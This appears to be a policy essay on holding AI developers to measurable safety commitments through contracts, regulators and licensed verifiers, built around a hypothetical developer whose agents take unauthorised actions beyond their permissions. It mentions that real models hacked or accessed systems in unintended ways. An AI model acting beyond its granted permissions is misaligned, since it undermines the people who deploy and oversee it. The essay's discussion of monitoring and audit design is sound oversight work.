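Unlike a law, which binds every firm in a category, a contract binds only the firms that sign it, so the state has to offer them something in return. This is easiest when the state is buying a service. A health ministry that pays Developer D for agents to process medical records can pay less than the full price if the agents open records they shouldn't. The state can also grant a concession, which gives a company the right to run a service, such as a toll road, and charge the public for it.

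Governments also sign agreements when they have no law to rely on. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements of this kind, with Anthropic and OpenAI. No federal law then required developers to let the government test their models.

Relying on consent lets the developers with the most to hide decline to sign. And when a health ministry buys agents from D, the contract doesn't cover what D's agents do for banks unless the ministry insists on terms that apply to all of D's customers.

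### What the contract has to settle

A performance contract needs at least eight clauses. The examples for D are invented.

| Clause | What the parties have to agree | Example for Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and data source | What counts as one event, and whose records supply the count | Unauthorised actions, counted from complete agent logs |
| Baseline | Performance at the start, over a stated period | 5 per million tasks over the previous year |
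| Target | The required level and the period for judging it | At most 5 per million tasks each month |
| Payment | What each event above or below the target costs or earns | $2 million for each event above 60 a month |
| Audit rights | Who may see which records, and how quickly | Any log within two working days |
| Disputes | Who decides, by when, and who holds the money meanwhile | A panel within 60 days; D pays first and may get a refund |
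| Revision | Which events justify new terms, and who must agree | A changed mix of tasks; never D alone |
| Termination and continuity | When the state may end the contract, and who runs the service afterwards | Six bad months in a row; D keeps its agents running for six months more |

The last clause matters because the state can't credibly threaten to cancel after a bad month if a hospital needs a year to replace D's agents. D should therefore have to hand over the hospital's data in a form that a competitor can use, and keep the old agents running at the old price while the hospital switches.

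### Contracts with state enterprises

The average record of performance contracts is poor. *Information, Incentives, and Commitment* (Shirley and Xu, 1998) examined 12 contracts between governments and state-owned monopolies in six developing countries. It found serious flaws in all 12, and no pattern of improvement in productivity or profitability that could be attributed to the contracts.

Shirley and Xu blame poor information, weak incentives and a lack of commitment. Suppose a state power company loses 25% of its electricity to theft and bad wiring, and its managers know they could cheaply reduce this to 18%. If they tell the ministry that 23% would be hard to reach, the ministry can't prove otherwise, and they can collect a bonus for doing very little. If the bonus is only a week's pay, they may not bother to cut off influential customers who don't pay. And if the ministry promised to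 let the company raise its prices but backs down before an election, the managers can hardly sue the ministry that appointed them, but they do have a good excuse for missing every target.

Shirley and Xu also studied China, where the government had signed such contracts with very many firms. *The empirical effects of performance contracts* covers more than 400 state enterprises, mostly in competitive industries. On average, the contracts did not raise productivity and may have reduced it. They did more harm where incentives were weak and where the contracts didn't help the government learn more about the firm. But measures of commitment were unrelated to the results, which casts some doubt on commitment as part of the explanation.

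The contracts were as ineffective in competitive firms as in monopolies, so we shouldn't assume that competition between AI developers would make such contracts work. Design did matter in China, where the features that helped included profit targets and wages that rose more strongly with results. An AI regulator can copy the stronger incentives, but no single number captures as much of what we want from safety as profit does of what we want from a factory.

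### Uganda's water corporation

Uganda's National Water and Sewerage Corporation (NWSC), a state-owned utility, is the usual example of success. Its performance contract with its ministry sets key performance indicators, according to allAfrica. Mugisha, Berg and Katashaya (2004), in *Short-Term Initiatives to Improve Water Utility Performance in Uganda*, attribute this success to a series of short programmes since 1998, some involving private companies. NWSC's head office also signed incentive contracts with the teams that ran local water systems.

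NWSC has reported profits since 2004 and used them to extend its network. According to Bukedde's *NWSC hits a record high operating sh162b surplus*, it had an operating surplus of 162 billion shillings (roughly $45 million) in the 2024/25 financial year, and its operating costs rose by only 1% while it connected about 60,000 more homes and laid 500 kilometres of main pipes. In 2018 a regional association of water regulators ranked it second among the largest utilities in eastern and southern Africa, although it did less well at sanitation.

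NWSC's *5 Year Strategic Plan 2025-2030* (2026) aims to reduce non-revenue water, which leaks, is stolen or is never billed, to 28% by 2030. NWSC therefore still earns nothing from more than a quarter of its water after almost three decades of incentive schemes.

UG Standard (2025) reports that Silver Mugisha, who now runs NWSC, told staff that many of them had been free riding on the team incentives in the internal contracts. If 20 people share a bonus equally, each gets only a twentieth of what their own extra effort earns. NWSC therefore decided to set individual targets and assess them quarterly.

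Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Mugisha, Berg and Muhairwe wrote *Using Internal Incentive Contracts to Improve Water Utility Performance*, and two of the three were NWSC managers, one of them the managing director. It is also hard to separate the effect of the contracts from the effects of the corporation's other changes. But internal contracts might plausibly work better than the ones Shirley and Xu studied, because a head office knows much more about pipes and meters than a ministry does, and it can pay bonuses to the people who repair them. A contract with D could copy this by requiring D to tie part of its managers' pay to the monthly count of unauthorised actions.

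### Concessions and low bids

Even a well-written contract may not last. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers nearly 1,000 Latin American concessions from the mid-1980s to 2000. *Renegotiations* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2014) reports its finding that the parties had renegotiated 54.4% of the transport contracts and 74.4% of the water contracts. In a narrower sample of 307 water and transport projects in five countries, the parties renegotiated 162, on average three and a half years after signing. Later figures from the same line of research, reproduced by the International Transport Forum (ITF), are higher, at 68% overall and 92% for water, with renegotiation coming after an average of 3.1 years.

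The companies asked for most of these renegotiations, and they often got higher tariffs or smaller or later investment obligations. Governments reopened contracts too. In 2012, for example, Brazil's government changed electricity tariffs unilaterally, according to GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20. Some of these changes were sensible, since nobody can foresee everything that will happen to a water system over 20 years. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* distinguishes renegotiations that leave both sides better off from those that only shift money from one to the other.

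The prospect of renegotiation also distorts the bidding. Say that running a city's water supply costs £100 million a year, and an honest company bids £105 million a year for a 20-year concession, which would earn it £100 million in total. A rival with the same costs bids £95 million a year and wins. After losing £5 million a year for three years, it says it can't go on, and the city agrees to pay £110 million a year because finding a replacement would be slow and embarrassing. Over the 20 years, the rival makes £155 million, and the city pays £55 million more than the honest company would have charged. If bidders expect this, the concession goes to the company that negotiates best, even if another could run the water supply for less.

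An AI developer could make a low bid on safety as well as on price. If D offers a limit of 5 unauthorised actions per million tasks and a competitor offers 1, the competitor may win, release a new model eight months later and claim that the old limit no longer makes sense. The state could discourage this by making bidders deposit a bond, refusing any relief in the first two years and inviting new bids if the winner needs a much looser limit. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* also stresses that a regulator should be in place before the government awards the contract. The same research found that price caps were fragile. A company under a cap bears any rise in its costs, which gives it a reason to ask for relief. D would be in a similar position if a fixed limit made it bear the whole risk of its customers starting to use its agents for more dangerous work.

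### Three kinds of AI promise

A developer's promise is much more reliable if it has a metric, a counterparty who can insist on it, a remedy if the developer breaks it, and a term that prevents the developer from changing it unilaterally. The table applies these four criteria to the three existing forms of promise.

| Form | Metric | Counterparty | Remedy | Bar to unilateral revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
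| Government purchasing contract | Only if the agency writes one in | The agency | Withheld payment or cancellation | Yes, for the developer |
| White House accord | None | Nobody with an enforceable right | None | None |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, until February 2026 | Thresholds that Anthropic wrote and judged | None | None | None beyond Anthropic's own procedures |

Purchasing contracts work best, but they give the state only as much leverage as the purchase is worth to the developer. If D earns $200 million of its $20 billion revenue from the government, it might accept losing that 1% to avoid a three-month delay that would cost $500 million. The leverage grows if all agencies insist on the same terms, or if hospitals and banks adopt them.

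OpenAI has suggested a "procurement gate" for federal purchases of AI in a blueprint for national legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the gate, like the audits and evaluations in the same blueprint, relies on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. For instance, an agency can't limit its purchases to models that have passed an audit until somebody has decided what the audit covers.

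Governments can be unreliable partners too. American federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience. In June 2026, the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 for a time, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme. A developer that expects such interventions has less reason to trust promised rewards for good performance. The administration also kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and ARI (2026) and other groups asked the president in September to publish it. If the terms are secret, the public can't tell whether a developer met them or officials excused a failure.

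### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

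None of these layers has a numerical target. The closest is a promise, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This covers much the same behaviour as D's unauthorised actions. Read literally, it sets a limit of zero, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both exceeded that summer. The limit has no practical effect because the accord doesn't require anyone to count violations.

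Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It contains no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so six auditors could each check something different. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies would be less exposed to antitrust claims if the government set the standards.

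The government has since applied some pressure. In October its new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

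These dates can expose a company that does nothing, but a company could meet them without becoming safer. It could hire an auditor on time in a month when its agents' unauthorised actions doubled. The accord also remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Developers' own published commitments are the easiest promises to change. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards for a more capable model. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

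Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

These reasons are serious, because if D stops for six months and its competitors don't, people are still exposed to the competitors' models. But a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the developer, and competition was always the most likely reason it would. Anthropic had made its promise to nobody in particular, so nobody outside the company could test its reasons before the change took effect. Even California's law allows a developer to drop such a pledge from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.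 Consumer protection law probably doesn't help much either, because it can punish a company for lying about its practices, but a company that openly withdraws a promise isn't lying.

A contract could have dealt with the problem of competitors in advance. The state could ask every frontier developer to agree to pause under stated conditions, with the obligation taking effect only once all of them had signed, so that no developer would have to stop alone. The state, rather than the developers, would decide whether a new competitor had become strong enough to release them from their promise, since each developer would have an interest in saying yes.

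### A specimen clause for Developer D

Suppose D signs a contract with the state that covers all 10 million of its agents' monthly tasks. D's past records show 2 unauthorised actions per million routine tasks, such as sorting emails, and 17 per million system tasks, such as repairing software. It carries out 8 million of the former and 2 million of the latter, which gives 16 + 34 = 50 unauthorised actions a month. All of these figures are invented, and so is the clause:

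1. **Definition.** An unauthorised action is any action by one of D's agents outside the permissions on record when the task began. All such actions within one task count as one, but a task that includes a severe action listed in Annex A counts as 100. A task is one complete request from a user. A system task is a task that nobody could complete without running code or changing a computer's settings. All other tasks are routine.
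2. **Monthly count.** By the tenth day of each month, D reports its tasks and unauthorised actions for the previous month, separately for routine and system tasks. D's limit is 2 per million routine tasks plus 17 per million system tasks.
3. **Audit access.** D keeps complete logs of all tasks for 24 months. The state's auditor chooses which logs to inspect, and D supplies them within two working days. Each task for which D can't supply a log counts as one unauthorised action.
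4. **Revision.** A new model does not change either rate. If the mix of tasks changes, D's limit changes with it, but it may not exceed 7 per million tasks overall without the state's written consent. Either party may ask the disputes panel to change a rate, and the panel decides within 60 days. The existing terms apply until then. Neither party may change this clause alone, and the state publishes every change with the reasons for it.

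Suppose D releases a better model, and customers start giving its agents more system tasks. The agents now carry out 6 million routine tasks and 4 million system tasks a month. If their rate of unauthorised actions on each kind of task hasn't changed, they will commit about 12 + 68 = 80 a month. Under a fixed limit of 50 with a dead band of 10, D would owe $40 million for the month, although its agents hadn't become worse at either kind of task. The clause raises the limit to 70, the most that the ceiling of 7 per million allows, so with the same dead band D would owe nothing. The clause has a ceiling because people are exposed to more unauthorised actions even if D isn't to blame, and the state should have to decide openly whether to accept that.

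System tasks need a careful definition because each one raises D's limit more than a routine task does. If D could relabel a million routine tasks as system tasks, its limit would rise by 15. A definition based on the permissions D grants would be even worse, since D could raise its limit by letting its email agents run code when they don't need to. The clause therefore refers to what the task requires, and the auditor needs to see the logs themselves instead of D's totals.

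D might also ask for a grace period after each release while it learns how customers use the new model. If the state agreed to three months and D released a model every four months, the limit would apply for only three months a year. It is better to keep the old rates in force and refund D later if the panel finds they were unfair. The same approach works for a new kind of task with no record, such as controlling laboratory robots. D could start under the rate for system tasks, and the panel could set a separate rate after six months of data.

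## Choosing who regulates

Developer D's contract depends on an auditor who picks which logs to inspect, a panel that settles disputes and officials who can agree to a higher limit. If a minister can replace all of them at D's request, the limit of 5 unauthorised actions per million tasks will do little to constrain D. Many countries address this problem in utilities by appointing an independent regulator. The leading American proposals for AI would instead give much of the work to private firms. This creates a different problem, because the developers would choose and pay those firms.

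### What makes a regulator independent

A regulator's independence comes from legal rules. Its head serves a fixed term, say six years, and ministers can dismiss her only for misconduct or incapacity, not for an unpopular decision. The regulator has its own funding, usually a compulsory fee on the firms it regulates, so ministers can't punish it by cutting its budget. It publishes reasons for its decisions, so outsiders can check whether it favored D over its competitors. Firms can appeal to a court or tribunal. Ministers may set general policy in public but may not tell the regulator how to decide D's case.

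Water companies' licences, for example, require them to pay the fees that fund Ofwat, and they can't take that money to a friendlier regulator. A company that rejects Ofwat's price control can have the Competition and Markets Authority decide instead.

These rules protect a regulator only if politicians obey them or courts enforce them. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term had not ended. An American AI regulator might therefore have less independence in practice than its statute provides.

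### A state that can bind itself

The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller gave the best-known argument for such rules in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), which compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They start from the fact that utilities spend enormous sums on things they can't move. Suppose a water company spends £1 billion on pipes, needs £50 million a year to run them and expects a 7% return, so it needs revenue of £120 million a year. Once the pipes are in the ground, a minister who wants cheaper water before an election can cut prices until the company's revenue falls to £60 million. The company will keep operating, because this still covers its running costs and it can't dig up the pipes and sell them. But a company that foresees this won't lay the pipes, or will demand very high prices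 from the start, so customers are better off if the minister can't make the cut.

Levy and Spiller found that quite different systems of regulation could work if they had three restraints: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the system, and institutions, such as courts, that enforce both. Making an agency formally independent provides at most some of these restraints.

The argument applies less strongly to AI developers, whose chips can do other work or be sold. But money spent on safety often can't be recovered. If D spends $300 million on monitoring because the government has promised shorter waits for careful developers, and a new government scraps the promise, D has lost most of that money. The Trump administration's informal restrictions on new models in June 2026 give developers some reason to worry about this. The U.S. House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow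 federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. A developer could ask a court to strike down any other federal restriction imposed on those grounds.

The public also needs a state that can bind itself. A government may want to excuse D's bad months because D is building a data centre in a marginal constituency or because the army uses its models. A regulator that ministers can't direct is more likely to charge D anyway.

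The opposing concern is that independence removes decisions from democratic control. How much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for better medicine is a question of values, and knowledge of machine learning gives nobody a special right to answer it. An independent regulator can also end up serving the industry it regulates (regulatory capture), and voters cannot then directly remove its leaders. Companies already have considerable influence on the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) cites reporter Rebecca Kern's account that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed.

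Elected politicians could reasonably set the level of safety, in public and for several years at a time, and leave the regulator to apply it. The legislature would decide whether D's limit is 2 or 5 per million, and the regulator would decide whether 62 unauthorised actions in a month was a breach. Politicians could still change the limit, but they would have to change it for every developer and defend the change openly.

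### A public agency, licensed verifiers or the developer itself

Somebody still has to examine the models and the logs. The table compares three ways to arrange this, using D's unauthorised actions as the example.

| Design | Who produces the figures | Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency that tests | Agency staff, from D's logs and their own tests | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory fee | It can compare all developers and has no clients to please | It needs scarce experts and is exposed to political pressure |
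| Licensed verifiers | A private firm with a government licence | Usually D | Firms can compete to develop better tests | They may want to please D |
| Self-reporting with audit | D, with an auditor who checks the records | D | It is cheap and quick to set up | D's own rules may be too weak |

AISI and CAISI test models for their governments, but neither can fine a developer for the results. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would require high-risk systems to undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release and would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. The Illinois law relies on self-reporting with audits.

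All three designs face the same technical difficulty, because even an independent assessor will get wrong answers from a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### Regulatory markets

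*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the most developed case for private assessors. Gillian Hadfield is a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

Hadfield and Clark think the usual choices of regulator both fail. Governments have a technical deficit because they can't turn broad legal duties into technical requirements fast enough. Having industry bodies write the technical standards instead creates a democratic deficit, because private actors then make value judgements that belong to the public. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what result it wants and that private regulators compete to find the best way of getting it.

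The government first sets the required outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator. Finally, the government audits the private regulators against the outcome and makes rules to keep them competitive and honest.

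In D's case, the government might set the limit of 5 unauthorised actions per million tasks and license three private regulators. One might have inspectors read a sample of logs, a second might use its own AI model to check all of them, and a third might require D to restrict what its agents can do. D would choose one and follow its rules. Hadfield and Clark would allow private regulators to write requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations, so they would have far more power than ordinary auditors. If the second regulator's clients had the fewest unauthorised actions for the money they spent, other developers would have a reason to switch to it, which would give its competitors a reason to improve.

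Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators will operate worldwide, with a licence from each government. Countries that agreed on an outcome could recognise each other's tests, and a country that wanted something unusual could have it, probably at a higher price.

They concede that regulatory markets won't work, or be appropriate, in all circumstances. The government would also have to preserve competition and integrity among private regulators, so it would still need its own experts. They doubt the public sector will build the new tools regulation needs. That seems too pessimistic, since AISI, a government body, has produced some of the best evidence on what AI agents do without permission.

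Two other conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI. First, the government can only audit anyone against outcomes it can observe, which rules out catastrophes. Second, a market for private regulators needs enough customers. If five frontier developers share three regulators, each regulator has one or two clients, and losing one could ruin it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a federal version of this system, though private verifiers would have less power than Hadfield and Clark propose. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

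| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
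| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

**Acceptable risk.** The verifier judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose D's new model will bring benefits of $30 billion a year and has a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes.

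This test is very permissive. A 1% yearly risk is 100 times Britain's upper limit for nuclear plants, and this catastrophe would affect an enormous number of people. The test also allows a model to pose more danger to everyone else if it makes more money for its users. It doesn't require cheap improvements either. D wouldn't have to spend $50 million to halve the risk, because the benefits already outweigh it. The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If another verifier thought the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the expected damage would be $50 billion and the model would fail.

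**The verifier's plan.** To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan that sets out its metrics, benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

So the verifier, not Congress, would propose the numbers that define "acceptable". Licensed verifiers could have different metrics, and D could hire the one whose metrics suited it. The choice of verifier could matter a lot, since AISI's and OpenAI's simulations ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders. It would be safer for the government to prescribe a few common metrics and let verifiers add their own.

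**Compliance and adequacy.** D is a very large developer, so it would need both an auditor and a verifier. The auditor checks whether D followed its own safety framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework and D's other safeguards are good enough. If D's framework promised to review a random 1% of agent logs, an auditor could confirm that D had reviewed 100,000 of its 10 million monthly tasks. But if there were 50 unauthorised actions a month, the review would find about one every two months. A competent verifier would object because D would pass the audit while missing 99% of the unauthorised actions.

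The verifier sends its report to D and the Under Secretary at the same time, so D can't hide it. D then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another 7 days to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier later concludes that its approval no longer holds, it must report this within a week.

**Loss of licence.** The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure occurred because the developer ignored that recommendation. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and loss of independence from the industry.

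This makes verifiers answerable for results, but catastrophes are too rare for the results to show much, so the Under Secretary would need her own investigation to tell good verifiers from lucky ones. The exception might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, making it harder for D to see which ones matter.

**Independence.** The bill is stronger on giving reasons and allowing appeals than on the other protections. Emergency orders require written findings, final orders are public apart from redactions, and developers can get a hearing and then go to court. But the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, appoints the Under Secretary, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The Secretary also makes the final decision on emergency orders. The only fees in the bill pay for the register, so the rest of the work would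 depend on money from Congress.

### The bill's progress since September

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. OpenAI had not previously backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte said two days later that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the bill could become part of a larger package eligible for a floor vote in December.

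The bill's sponsors have since come to disagree about its content. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Obernolte's office presented this as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill under which stronger state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November.

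Trahan's outline would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The last change would fill a large gap in the original bill, which lets a verifier recommend that D fix its monitoring but doesn't let officials order D to do so until a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix such weaknesses earlier.

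The bill is unlikely to pass in its original form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they have less reason to accept a compromise now. According to Broadband Breakfast, Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits and would reject any bill that stops states from going further.

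### California and Connecticut

California already has a law on licensed verifiers, SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The framework sets requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

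SB 813 became law without the liability shield in its earlier versions, although AI Frontiers states that the bill itself failed. The shield was the main reward for taking part. Under the final law, D doesn't have to hire a verifier, and a certificate won't protect it in court. D may still want a certificate if customers, insurers or government buyers ask for one. If none of them do, the developers that volunteer will probably be those that expect to do well.

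Connecticut offers a stronger incentive, a partial liability shield. Its broad AI law, enacted in spring 2026, includes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Connecticut enacted the pilot several months before California's framework, although McNerney's office calls California's the first in the nation. The pilot could produce useful evidence if the state records which developers each verifier approved and what their models did afterwards. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

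### When developers choose and pay their assessors

The main objection to licensed verifiers, which AI Frontiers sets out, is that they have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. Similarly, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

Suppose a verifier has two clients, D and one competitor, and each pays it $20 million a year. The verifier discovers that D's monitoring is inadequate. If it reports this, there is a 30% chance that D will switch to another verifier, an expected loss of $6 million a year. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence, which would lose it both clients, an expected loss of $2 million a year. The verifier therefore makes more money by keeping quiet as long as the chance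 of discovery is below 15%.

Most assessors are probably more honest than this. But D can choose among verifiers, and those that rarely cause trouble will tend to get more work. The FRONTIER Act forbids D from making its auditor's fee depend on the results, and bars each company from having a financial interest in the other. The Act leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. None of these provisions prevents D from hiring a different auditor or verifier the next year.

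The most direct remedy is for the regulator to assign a verifier to each developer. D then can't switch verifiers, so in this example the verifier loses no business by being honest, and even a small chance of discovery makes silence the worse choice. Random assignment would also keep ministers from choosing a lenient verifier for a company they favor. But verifiers would no longer have to compete for clients, which was much of the reason for having a market. The regulator can restore some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings hold up when it checks them.

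Under pooled fees, all developers pay into a fund, and the regulator pays the verifiers from it. This stops D from offering more money for a more favorable report. But if D still chooses its verifier and the fund pays verifiers per client, the verifier loses the same $20 million when D leaves. Pooling therefore works best with assignment.

Good evidence for that combination comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within its limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so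 we can't tell how much each contributed. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about catastrophic risk.

Rotation, which forces D to change verifiers every few years, is weaker. A verifier in its last year with D has no renewal to lose, and its successor may expose what it missed. But the outgoing verifier will still need new clients, and the other developers may have heard that it was strict. Each new verifier also needs months to learn how D's systems work. With only three licensed verifiers, D would soon be back to the first.

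Liability gives verifiers a stronger financial reason to report problems. If the verifier in the example also had to pay $100 million when the government discovered what it had hidden, its expected loss from keeping quiet would rise from $2 million to $7 million, making honesty the more profitable choice. The FRONTIER Act largely rules this out by giving verifiers immunity. A compromise would be to make them liable for careless work but cap the liability at a few times their annual fee, so that a catastrophe they had honestly failed to foresee wouldn't bankrupt them. Another option is to require developers to carry insurance.

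### Paying verifiers for problems found

Another idea is to pay verifiers a bounty for each problem they find, but Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both Eyes Open* that this can be self-defeating. They built a game-theoretic model of a regulatory market in which developers choose whether to be careful and private regulators choose whether to invest in better detection. Over time, each group copies whatever has earned its members the most.

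Suppose good detection costs a verifier $10 million a year, and the government pays the verifier $15 million for each reckless developer it catches. At first the verifier makes money. Developers then see that recklessness gets caught and become careful. With nobody left to catch, the verifier loses $10 million a year and stops looking, so recklessness becomes profitable for developers again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying verifiers unless the government discovers that they missed a problem they should have caught. A verifier paid $12 million makes a $2 million profit even if every developer is careful, and it has a reason to keep looking because it could lose the payment if it misses something. This result is theoretical, and real verifiers may care about their reputations as well as their income, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

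The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences works similarly, since a verifier keeps its income until the government catches it failing. But D can also take away that income, and may do so because the verifier found too much. Assigning verifiers and pooling fees would remove D's power to do this. The government would still have to discover what verifiers missed, which means repeating some of their tests and reading some of the same logs. So even a system of licensed verifiers needs a public agency that can test models itself.

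## Checking the reported figures

If Developer D must pay $2 million for each unauthorised action beyond its limit, it saves $2 million for each one it leaves out of its report. D keeps the logs, so it will usually know more about them than any verifier. Regulators of electricity, water and cars have dealt with companies that gave them wrong figures for years, and their decisions record how it happened and who noticed.

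### Four ways a figure goes wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong figure is honest error. Jacobs' *Annual Performance Report 2025/26 Performance Commitments Independent Assurance Report* (2026), an audit of the English company South West Water, found that the company had overstated the length of one loss of treatment capacity by a day. Jacobs took this as a sign that extracting data by hand is risky. The mistake made the company look slightly worse, so it had no reason to make it on purpose.

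A figure can also rest on a narrow definition. South West Water considered leaving out of its flooding figures homes that sewage had entered through open gullies, which belong to the property owner. Ofwat's definition allows this only if the gully itself caused the flood. The company is contesting Ofwat's reading but included the floods. D could similarly argue about whether an agent's permission to "fix the server" covered changing a password.

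When a developer optimises for the test, the score is accurate but no longer measures what the regulator thinks it measures. The Regulatory Review calls this "teaching to the test", and a developer can do it without making any false statement. The last cause is falsification, where someone knowingly reports a false figure.

The four causes need different remedies. Better records reduce honest errors, and the regulator can settle definitions in advance. It should respond to optimisation by using a different test, and to falsification by punishing it. Honest error and falsification can look the same from outside, but honest errors should go in both directions. Suppose an auditor finds 20 mistakes in D's monthly counts, and 19 of them favour D. If mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt D, at least 19 of the 20 would favour D only about one time in 50,000.

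### Southern California Edison

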